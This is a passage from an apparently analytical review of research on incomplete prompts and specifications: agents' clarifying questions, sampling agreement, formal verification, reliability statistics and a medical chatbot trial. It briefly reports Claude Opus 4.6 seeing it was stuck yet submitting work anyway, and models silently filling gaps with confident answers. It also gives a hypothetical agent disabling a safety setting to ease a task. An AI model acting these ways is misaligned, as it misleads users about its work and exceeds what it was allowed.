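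The defects also made human judgments less consistent. Two of the researchers independently judged which requirements the code implemented, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.90 for the clean requirements and 0.74 for the defective ones.

The models in this experiment were given finished code, which could resolve many ambiguities. For example, if a requirement doesn't specify how fast a ball should move, the code does. A model that has to write the code doesn't have this information, so the same defects could affect it more.

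### Task difficulty and missing information

Difficulty appears to predict failure much better than wording does, but some of what these studies measure as difficulty may be missing information. Suppose a test requires a function name that the issue doesn't mention, as in one of the SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI audited. Every agent will probably fail repeatedly, and the task will look very hard. The missing name then adds to the variance between tasks, and nobody can distinguish its effect from real difficulty without comparing the issue with the tests.

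On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.83 by using the tests as well as the description and the repository. The tests may have revealed requirements that the description left out, or they may have shown how much work the task involved. The researchers note that their experiments can't separate explanations of this kind.

Completeness can be a strong predictor if someone knows exactly what is missing. Huang and colleagues' benchmark has seven versions of each job, and the success rates imply that the version an agent received explains about 25 per cent of the variance in outcomes. That is a large share for a single fact about the input, but the gaps in these prompts were severe, and six of every seven prompts had one. Gaps in ordinary prompts are probably milder and less evenly distributed, so they would explain less.

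The strong correlation that Ma and colleagues found between novices' requirements and output quality also depended on having a full list of each product's requirements. Users can't score a prompt without such a list, and if they had one, they could put it in the prompt.

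## Whether models reveal that a specification has gaps

An incomplete specification would do less harm if the model gave some sign of the gap. Repeated runs might produce different results when a request allows several readings, or the model might ask the user a question. Either would alert someone who had read the specification carefully and still missed the gap.

### Grouping programs by what they do

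Disagreement is easiest to measure in code, because programs can be run. Two programs can look different and still do the same thing, so researchers compare behaviour instead of text. They have a model write several programs from one description, run them all on the same inputs, and cluster the programs with identical outputs. For the request to "remove duplicates", programs that keep one copy of each number form one cluster, and programs that remove every number that appears more than once form another. Some tools treat a second cluster as evidence of a gap in the description. ClarifyGPT, for example, uses the difference between clusters to write a question for the user.

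*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested whether gaps lead to several clusters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B each wrote up to ten programs per task for HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and MBPP (378 short Python problems for beginners). The researchers counted the tasks on which all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong.

This happened even with the descriptions as published, on more than 3 per cent of HumanEval tasks, at least 10 per cent of MBPP tasks and, depending on the model, 18 to 32 per cent of LiveCodeBench tasks. One MBPP problem requires a function that finds the largest value in a list of mixed types. Given "Python", 4 and 5.5, the models' programs would return 5.5, the largest number, but the benchmark's tests require 4, the largest integer. The programs followed the more natural reading every time, so running the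 prompt again gave no hint that the author wanted something else.

The researchers also used versions of the MBPP tasks that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. These changes made programs disagree more on average, but in 23 to 55 per cent of the tasks a model's programs still all behaved in the same wrong way. GPT-4.1 mini's ten programs all agreed on 50.3 per cent of the ambiguous tasks, including 23.0 per cent where they agreed on a wrong behaviour, so nearly half of its unanimous results were wrong.

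"Wrong" here means different from what the original description asked for. Some of these programs were sensible answers to the altered text, and no program could satisfy a contradictory description, so the highest rates understate the models' skill. That distinction matters less to a user who wanted the original behaviour and received ten identical programs that did something else.

On LiveCodeBench, removing information from the problem statements barely changed the rate of unanimous errors. Contest problems often state the same fact more than once, and they are hard, so the models were probably repeating mistakes unrelated to gaps. A user can't tell from agreement alone whether the answers are wrong or, if they are, whether a gap caused the error.

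### Questions based on disagreement

Richter and Papadakis then simulated a conversation in which GPT-4.1 mini asked a question whenever its programs fell into more than one cluster. A second language model, given the intended behaviour, played the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the success rate rose from 36.4 to 51.3 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for the original descriptions.

On 23.0 per cent of the tasks, the programs agreed from the start but were wrong, so the user received a wrong program without being asked anything. Another 25.7 per cent ended with a wrong program after at least one question. Richter and Papadakis explain that the questions can only be about differences between programs the model has already written. If two wrong programs differ in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists and the real misunderstanding remains.

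### How many agreeing samples are enough

Suppose a model would produce a different behaviour in a share ε of its runs. The chance that k independent runs all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. To keep that chance at or below δ, the user needs

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

samples, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. Ten agreeing samples then rule out only alternatives that the model would produce more than about 26 per cent of the time, since

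1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

To rule out an alternative that appears in 5 per cent of outputs with 95 per cent confidence, the user needs 59 samples (log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4). For one that appears in 1 per cent, the user needs about 300. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 samples for every MBPP task would cost $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or roughly a dollar per short function. An agent that deletes branches would also need a separate copy of the repository for each sample.

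Even 300 samples show only the programs the model tends to write. If the model never writes the program the user wants, the formula can correctly show that alternatives are rare even though every sample is wrong. Going from 10 to 25 samples reduced GPT-4.1 mini's unanimous errors from 11.1 to 8.5 per cent on the published MBPP tasks and left them at 3.0 per cent on HumanEval.

The inputs used for the comparison can also hide differences. Richter and Papadakis mostly used the benchmarks' own test inputs, which someone writing a new program wouldn't have. When a language model supplied the inputs instead, apparent agreement on wrong programs became slightly more common on most of the benchmarks.

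Disagreement is therefore worth acting on when it appears, but agreement is weak evidence that a specification is complete.

### What happens when agents can ask

A question can reveal a gap without any repeated runs. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much questions help on long tasks. They started with tasks that agents could do and had a language model divide each request into separate pieces of information. The model rated how critical each piece was and how easily an agent could guess it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratings gave each piece a priority:

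priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of a required output file is critical and impossible to guess, so its priority is 1. An agent might find an input file by listing a folder, which lowers that file's priority to 0.5. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces from each request. One request to make a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue became a request to change their colour.

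Agents attempted each shortened task several times. The researchers called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably filled it in. They discarded requests that had become a different valid task, such as "find all users between 18 and 34" with the ages removed, which is a complete request for all users.

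The table shows results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use outside tools and services. The first three columns give the percentage of tasks solved, and the last gives the percentage of trials in which the agent asked a question when it could.

| Model | Full request | With gaps | With gaps, able to ask | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
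| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

Asking clarifying questions helped every model, but none regained its original score. Most of the benefit came from the outcome-critical gaps, where Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 14 to 70 per cent. Asking more often wasn't always better. GPT-5.2 asked in almost every trial but scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5.

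In these tests, the agents' instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, and the simulated user had the exact missing details. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in half of its trials.

On coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent of trials. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent. An agent that asks good questions about one kind of work may not do so about another.

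These figures don't measure how much harm gaps do in everyday use. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that the models could solve, which is why three of the models start at 100 per cent, and made half of the gaps on MCP-Atlas outcome-critical. A task also counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so a user who runs an agent once would see lower success rates.

How often an agent asks questions also depends on what it is told about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 trials when its instructions described a user waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. The questions it asked the executive were more productive on average, but the agent made less progress overall. Telling an agent not to interrupt therefore removes some warnings the user might want.

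### Asking about the right thing

An agent can notice that something is missing and still ask an unhelpful question. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed goals or conditions from 750 programming problems, or replaced exact terms with vague ones. They told eleven coding agents to ask about missing details rather than guess. In their first replies, the agents identified 54 to 66 per cent of the missing conditions. Over conversations of up to five turns, the best agent, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95 per cent of them and the worst recovered 39 per cent.

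One vague request was to "organize" a list by its "id" field. GPT5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without asking. Other agents asked questions such as "Can you provide more details?", which don't tell the user what to supply.

In *ClarEval*, if an agent's question missed the point, it was told that the user had no specific requirements and that it should follow standard practice. Real users may well say the same about a condition they have forgotten, and an agent could take that as permission to guess. The paper also concludes that agents handle missing information better than vague terms, but two of its tables give identical numbers for supposedly different measures, so its comparison of the three kinds of gap is unreliable.

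### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps are hard to see in the request alone. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks with an average of 3.8 gaps each. For example, a database task might require a count of "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The agents could ask a simulated person questions, and they had to resolve every gap to pass a task.

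With full information, the four models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved between 5.3 per cent (GPT-5.3-Codex) and 39.3 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6). On the coding tasks, no model solved more than 9.4 per cent. The researchers suggest that the many common patterns in programming make a guess look reasonable even when it is wrong for the project.

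Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had only the request. The difference was smallest for contradictions, where both conflicting statements are often in the text. A model asked to review a prompt before it starts may therefore miss many gaps that it would detect later, when it needs a particular value or finds several columns with similar names.

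A model that notices a gap may still not ask about it. In 45 per cent of one class of failures, those concerning how well it kept to the user's aims, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

### Agents that receive no warning

Most users don't warn an agent that their request might be incomplete. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave no such warning when they tested agents that search for sources and write long reports. To find out what people omit, they studied 176 questions that three junior researchers had revised to be more specific. The original versions most often lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or place (45 per cent), followed by precise terms (37 per cent) and preferences about the answer (33 per cent).

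The team then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions. All three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, most often answered without any sign of having detected the gap. When they did detect it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Those reports often lost more quality than reports where the agent detected nothing, perhaps because agents detect only the more serious gaps.

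The reports covered less of what the original question required, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. A reader could therefore check the sources of a report on the wrong country or decade and find nothing wrong. But the agents' searches used fewer words from the user's question and more that came from neither the question nor the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues suggest that software could watch for this change as a sign of missing information.

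There is less evidence on the newest models. GPT-6 Astra did well in the apartment test described earlier, where models could respond by asking a question, but those problems were short and self-contained, unlike the database and research tasks.

### Answering when a premise is missing

Another set of tests uses questions that cannot be answered because a necessary fact is missing. A good reply might ask for the fact, decline to answer, or give a formula that includes the unknown quantity. According to the review of earlier work in *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), models often give a confident answer instead. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes this as silently filling in the missing context or aim, then answering a different question from the one the user asked.

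Instructions don't reliably stop models from answering underspecified questions. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that these questions were the hardest category for every model in a test of conversations. Most models scored below 0.374 on them, while the large models scored between 0.750 and 0.779 on answerable questions. The benchmark's creators had also observed that models tended to answer even when the prompt told them to ask for more information.

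Training may be partly responsible. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored replies to 274 problems with missing premises, ranking clarifying questions highest, then conditional answers, then refusals, and invented facts lowest. Further training that rewarded only correct answers to complete problems raised Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.7 to 93.9, but lowered its score on the problems with missing premises from 22.8 to 8.7.

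The researchers then trained another copy on problems of which about 30 per cent had missing premises, and rewarded it for asking about them. It scored 51.7 on the incomplete problems and 91.5 on GSM8K. The models were small, and the training rewarded the same categories of reply that the test scored, so the gain might be smaller on ordinary requests. The result still shows that training can make a model less likely to answer a problem when premises are missing.

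### Why an unstated limit prompts no question

The agents in Huang and colleagues' study asked questions far more often when the goal was missing than when the limits were. A missing goal or target interrupts the work. For example, an agent told to delete "the old branch" has to identify the branch, and if it finds three candidates, it needs some way to choose. It may choose badly, but it has encountered a problem it could resolve by asking.

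When a specification leaves out a limit, nothing during the run reveals the gap. For example, a rule to delete idle merged branches also applies to a release branch that is idle and merged, and the command to delete it runs without an error.

An experiment on small models supports this explanation. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported statements to math problems that lacked a needed fact. One problem asked for Jones's earnings. When the added statement was useless (Jones was born in Ohio), one model replied that it couldn't work out the earnings because the problem gave no financial information. When the statement was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model used that price and answered $42.

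Four models with up to 26 billion parameters were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to report that the problem was unanswerable when given a usable statement. Accepting a price that the user supplies is often reasonable, so Madiraju doesn't treat these answers as plain errors. The result suggests that models look for gaps mainly when they can't proceed, and an unstated limit doesn't stop an agent from proceeding.

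This also explains an apparent exception in LHAW. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.7 per cent of the MCP-Atlas tasks with a missing constraint, and 40.8 points more when it could ask questions. LHAW's constraints include thresholds, dates and methods, which an agent may need to finish the task. It can't list the "top customers" without knowing what "top" means, but it can finish a clean-up without knowing which branches to keep.

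Repeated runs are no better at revealing such a limit. If every run applies the same three-month rule, every run deletes the release branch and the results agree.

Training could make agents ask more often. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions that matched a gap, and it became better at finding gaps, both in the kind of task it had trained on and in a kind it hadn't. The reward depended on a list of gaps that people had created, so the training could teach the model to look for similar omissions but could not supply a rule that nobody had written down.

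The user also has to think of the missing detail when asked. A programmer who has forgotten the release branch may reply "no" if the agent asks whether to keep anything else. The programmer is much more likely to remember it if the question names the branches the agent is about to delete.

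## When a checked input can replace a checked output

A specification can be incomplete even when repeated runs agree and the model asks no clarifying questions. Even a complete specification only describes a correct output, so checking the specification does not show whether the actual output is correct. To rely on an output without checking it, a user needs good reason to trust that it will meet the specification, as there is with some kinds of software.

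### A compiler with a proof

Programmers write most software in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. Most programmers never read those instructions. They treat the source program as a specification of the compiled code and trust the compiler to follow it. But ordinary compilers have bugs, and the worst of these silently turn a correct program into a faulty one.

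Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of its own correctness. It translates a large subset of the C language into code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in aviation. The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result for all source programs that the compiler accepts:

Comp(source) = OK(code) ⟹ source ≈ code

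The left side means the compiler accepted the source program and produced code. The sign ≈ means the code does only what the source program allows. The compiler may instead report an error, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless, just as a contradictory specification counts as complete.

Leroy compares this with two other ways of trusting compiled code. In translation validation, a second program compares each piece of compiled code with its source and rejects the code if it can't show that they match. In proof-carrying code, the compiler delivers each program with a proof that it has some property, such as never accessing memory it shouldn't, and the recipient runs a checker on that proof. In both methods, a machine checks every output. Only a proof about the compiler itself lets a user rely on unchecked code.

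CompCert's guarantee doesn't apply if the source program can perform an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of a list. When Leroy's paper appeared in 2009, the proof didn't cover the parser, which reads the source text, or the assembler and linker, which produce the final file. The compiled program also keeps every mistake in the source, such as code that wrongly deletes release branches.

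### A proof for each program

For a machine-checked proof, somebody states a property of a particular program in a formal language, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the program has it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models suit this work because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. Users must trust the checker, which is a small program, but they don't have to trust the model.

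Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), so the result depends on the checker rather than on anyone reading them.

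The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports Claude's proof that 239 of the project's test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check built into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could try them all.

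The proofs don't show that the libraries produce the right output. A library for decoding pictures could return a blank image for every file and still have the proved property, because returning a blank image isn't a crash. The weak specification of the largest number in a list has the same fault, since it allowed 100. If S is the set of programs that don't crash, the proof raises P(S) to 1 but gives no information about P(A | S), the chance that such a program is acceptable.

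The proofs also leave out any part of a library that the test programs never call, and they apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a whole program for x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more widely used. The proofs in both projects are about compiled code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

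A verified product can fail in a part that the proof doesn't cover. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of how some firms advertise verification, describes a bug in an internal component of libcrux, a formally verified cryptography library. The component's maker could say that the fault lay outside the main library, but users of that library still got corrupted results. Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wants developers to explain what they verified, against which specification and under which assumptions.

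As proofs become easier to produce, stating what to prove becomes a larger share of the work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct, since a proof covers only its own model and specification.

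Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same bottleneck. People had to compare each definition and theorem with its informal meaning in a research paper, and this was harder than writing the proofs. They spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a human auditor could read them. A proof can therefore replace reading the code, but people still have to read the specification and notice what it omits.

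### Why a full prompt has neither link

The table compares the two kinds of link with an ordinary prompt.

| | Verified compiler | Machine-checked proof | Language model with a full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked in advance | The compiler | The formal specification | The prompt |
| Checked for each result | Nothing | The proof | Nothing |
| What the checks establish | The code does only what the source allows | The program has the stated property | The request says what the user wants |
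| What can still go wrong | Mistakes in the source, unverified parts | Unstated requirements, a wrong model of the computer | Any requirement, stated or unstated |

No theorem guarantees that a language model's output will follow the prompt, and the output isn't checked unless somebody adds a checker. Training makes the model likely to follow the prompt, but people can find out how likely only by checking outputs.

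Software around the model can enforce a single requirement. If the server blocks the deletion of release branches, the agent can't delete one, however it interprets the prompt. The programmer can test that setting once instead of checking for missing release branches after each run. This works only if the programmer remembered to protect the release branch, and the test doesn't show whether the agent deleted the nine finished feature branches.

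### What testing can't show

Some industries already depend on systems whose outputs nobody approves individually. A flight control computer may act ten times a second, and regulators want failure rates too low to measure. These industries rely heavily on requirements and the development process, which makes them the best precedent for input-based assurance.

The earlier formula for how many agreeing samples rule out a rare alternative also shows why low failure rates are hard to measure. If each output fails independently with probability p, the highest failure rate that n clean outputs leave plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which

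(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n outputs contain no failures, the user can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 outputs contain no failures, for example, the limit is about 1 per cent. To support a limit of one in 10,000, the user needs 30,000 outputs without a failure. A single failure among n outputs raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

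Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see its first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

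Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolate from an experiment in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

A clean record also says less about the future than it seems to. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in 1993 that software which has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length, if the record is all the evidence there is. For separate outputs, if every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible before the test, the chance that the next m outputs are all clean after n clean ones is

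(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300 outputs without a failure, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the next 300 will also contain none, and about a 3 per cent chance that the next 10,000 will. Other evidence that the system is reliable would raise these figures.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about software reliability. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful. He shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, but he doubts that measuring it is practical in every case.

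### How far the precedent reaches

Aviation regulators approve aircraft without requiring impractically long trials. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to show, for example, that they reviewed the software's requirements. It doesn't prescribe a direct measure of correctness. Someone who prepares a prompt with similar care might reasonably ask why the AI's output should need more checking than an autopilot's.

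Aircraft developers test the finished software extensively. They supplement those tests with evidence about how the software was developed, because tests alone can't show that it is safe enough. Engineers can also trace how a conventional program turns a requirement into an action, but nobody can yet trace a large language model's computation this way, and the same prompt can produce different outputs.

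Even in aviation, there is also little direct evidence that following the process standards makes software safe. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers have no feasible way to establish that life-critical software is as reliable as it has to be, and they don't propose process as a substitute for measurement. Users of language models are usually in an easier position because they can check an agent's output, such as a report or a list of branches to delete, before anything depends on it.

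### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Some aviation engineers have tried to state which properties a finished product must have, whatever process its makers followed. The effort began at a workshop that the US Federal Aviation Administration held in 2015. It led to three "overarching properties", which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains in a NASA paper:

- Intent means that the written record of what the product should do is a correct and complete account of what the people concerned want.
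- Correctness means that the product does what the record requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond what the record requires has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Holloway asks the reader to imagine an oracle that is never wrong. If it confirmed that a product had all three properties, officials could approve the product without knowing how it was made. Real officials have no oracle, so they need some insight into the process to judge whether the product has those properties.

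A complete specification addresses only Intent, which is close to the condition that S lie inside A. Suppose the programmer sends a perfect request to delete the nine finished feature branches. An agent that deletes only eight lacks Correctness, and one that deletes all nine but also switches off a safety setting to make the job easier lacks Innocuity. The programmer could forbid such extras in the request, but checking the request would not show whether the agent obeyed.

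A product can also have Correctness without Intent. In Holloway's example, a product built from mistaken requirements may do exactly what its record says.

The framework lets applicants assume, without justifying it, that the people concerned know enough to express what they want, so it doesn't address the problem of the forgotten release branch. But the framework still doesn't let anyone approve a product from its specification. The product must exist before its makers can show that it has any of the properties, and it must work correctly in the full system or in conditions that represent it.

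Holloway's paper isn't official guidance, and engineers disagree about the framework's value. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway (2025) defend the framework as a way to assess new technologies whose standards are still developing. They reject the idea that it applies only to aviation.

### Where output checking fails

Output checks have weaknesses too. They need a standard to check against, and that standard can have the same gap as the request. If the programmer writes a test that compares the remaining branches with the three-month rule, the test passes even when the release branch is gone. A test can also be too lenient, such as one that only checks for crashes and so accepts a program that runs smoothly and returns nonsense.

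Checking an output can still reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down, because it is easier to object to one result than to imagine every result the specification allows.

A second model can do the checking, but its verdicts vary in quality. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites Anthropic's figure that security contractors agreed with 89 per cent of the severity ratings Claude Mythos gave to software flaws. In another set of 27 findings, described in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, 14 severity ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high. Schneier on Security also notes that similar models that detect nearly every real flaw tend to report plausible flaws in code that has already been fixed. Such a checker would catch bad outputs but also reject many good ones.

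Voting among several outputs works only if they fail in different ways. Some code generators, such as AlphaCode, group their programs by behaviour and choose one from the largest groups. Richter and Papadakis point out that this method can't find a correct program when every candidate is based on the same misreading of the task.

Engineers met the same problem with human programmers. If three programs each fail independently on a share p of inputs, at least two of them fail together on a share of about 3p². Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The average failure rate was 0.0007, so if failures were independent, at least two of any three versions would have failed together on about 1.5 inputs in a million, but they did so far more often. Two language models that learned from similar text may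 also share mistakes, so one model's approval of another's work can add less assurance than it appears to.

Human reviewers know things that neither model was told, but they get tired, and someone who has approved 200 good outputs in a row probably won't read the next one as carefully as the first. They also run out of time. According to the title of Help Net Security's article, people have never checked most of the flaws that Mythos reported. And a reviewer won't know some of the requirements, like the one about keeping a traveller's sights close together.

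An imperfect check can still remove most failures. If 9 per cent of outputs fail and a reviewer catches two-thirds of the failures, 3 per cent of outputs are undetected failures. A more complete prompt might lower the 9 per cent, leaving fewer failures for the reviewer to miss.

### Testing a prompt before relying on it

A company can test a prompt and a model together on a sample of work, and then use them without checking every later output. The evidence for approving them comes from outputs rather than from reading the prompt. It supports a claim about the failure rate but, unlike checking each result, can't show which later outputs are wrong.

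The rule of three gives the strength of that claim if the sample resembles later work. Running a prompt 300 times on one email measures only how the model handles that email, so the company needs a sample of 300 emails like those it will receive. Even then, the sample may miss a rare kind of input. If one repository in 200 has an idle release branch, a random sample of 300 repositories has a 22 per cent chance of including none. The 1 per cent limit would still be correct, but the failures would all affect the same few customers.

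If the company changes the prompt to fix a failure, it has to start counting again with new inputs, because the earlier clean outputs came from a different prompt. It also has to start over after a model update.

The people who judge the sample also have to be right. If they notice only 60 per cent of failures, 300 outputs that looked clean support an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/(0.6 × 300), or about 1.7 per cent. Butler and Finelli note that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. But they find that if a system receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, engineers could expect to see a failure after only 16 days of testing, even at the extreme standard of reliability they consider. Testing a rarely used prompt could be similarly practical if a program can judge its outputs quickly and correctly.

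How many clean outputs are enough depends on what a failure costs. Let c be the cost of checking one output and L the loss from a failure that nobody catches. If the check always works, it is worth its cost when p × L is greater than c. After n clean tests, p is probably no higher than 3/n, so the company can reasonably skip the check if

n ≥ 3L / c

If a misfiled email costs $1 to fix and a check costs 10 cents, 30 clean tests are enough to justify not checking each output. If an agent's mistake would cost $50,000 and a check costs $5, the company needs 30,000 clean tests. Checking each output is then cheaper than testing in advance, unless the company expects to run the task more than 30,000 times.

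If a failure could ruin the company, average costs are a poor guide, and the company should check each action or make the harmful ones impossible. Advance testing therefore suits frequent, similar tasks whose failures are small or reversible, such as sorting support requests. A programmer cleaning up one repository once has no later runs that would benefit from the testing, and can read the list of twelve branches before the agent deletes them.

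## What is checked in medicine and other high-stakes uses

Doctors can often agree on the right response to a case before a model is tested on it, so researchers can give the model all the facts and count its mistakes. They can then measure what happens when ordinary people have to supply those facts themselves. A wrong medical answer can kill someone, so medicine is a hard test of the argument for leaving outputs unchecked.

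### Full case descriptions and real users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, each with symptoms, medical history and some irrelevant details. They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the right level of care, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each case.

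The trial had 1,298 adult participants in the UK. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant responded to up to two scenarios by choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind their choice, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows percentages of responses or conversations.

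| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

Participants who used a model did much worse than the models did alone. In each group that used a model, fewer than 34.5 per cent of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2 per cent gave the right level of care. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model, and did about as well on the level of care.

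The last column matters even for users who describe their symptoms perfectly. The scenarios contained enough information for three doctors to agree on the level of care, but the models chose that level only 56.3 per cent of the time on average.

### What patients left out and what they did with the replies

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when they had the full scenario, and in about 69 per cent of conversations with participants. This first loss, about 26 points, happened before participants chose among the model's suggestions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

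The models were also at fault. In two conversations, the model focused almost entirely on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". When two participants sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss, between the conversation and the participant's final answer, was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations but appeared in fewer than 34.5 per cent of final answers, so participants failed to use a correct suggestion in at least a third of cases. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, so they picked the right suggestions only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random. The trial doesn't show whether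 they misunderstood the replies, disbelieved them or lost track of them.

A fuller first message could have prevented much of the first loss but not the second. Only the participants checked the output, and they lacked the knowledge to do it. A doctor reading the same conversations would probably have rejected many of the wrong suggestions.

The models date from 2024, and the participants were only imagining that they were ill. Newer models may well ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly. But the usual ways of testing a model without people would have missed these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of participants using it succeeded. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and its results for each scenario had no relationship to those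 of real participants. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) suggests that automated tests may overestimate how much models help because they assume that users know which facts to share.

### When a case description is complete enough

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), giving the model full rather than limited patient information raised its diagnostic accuracy from 0.69 to 0.91 on one set of cases, from 0.60 to 0.88 on another and from 0.58 to 0.86 on a third. The model had to give a conclusion either way, and with limited information it was still right more often than not. A patient who gets a correct answer therefore can't infer that the description was complete.

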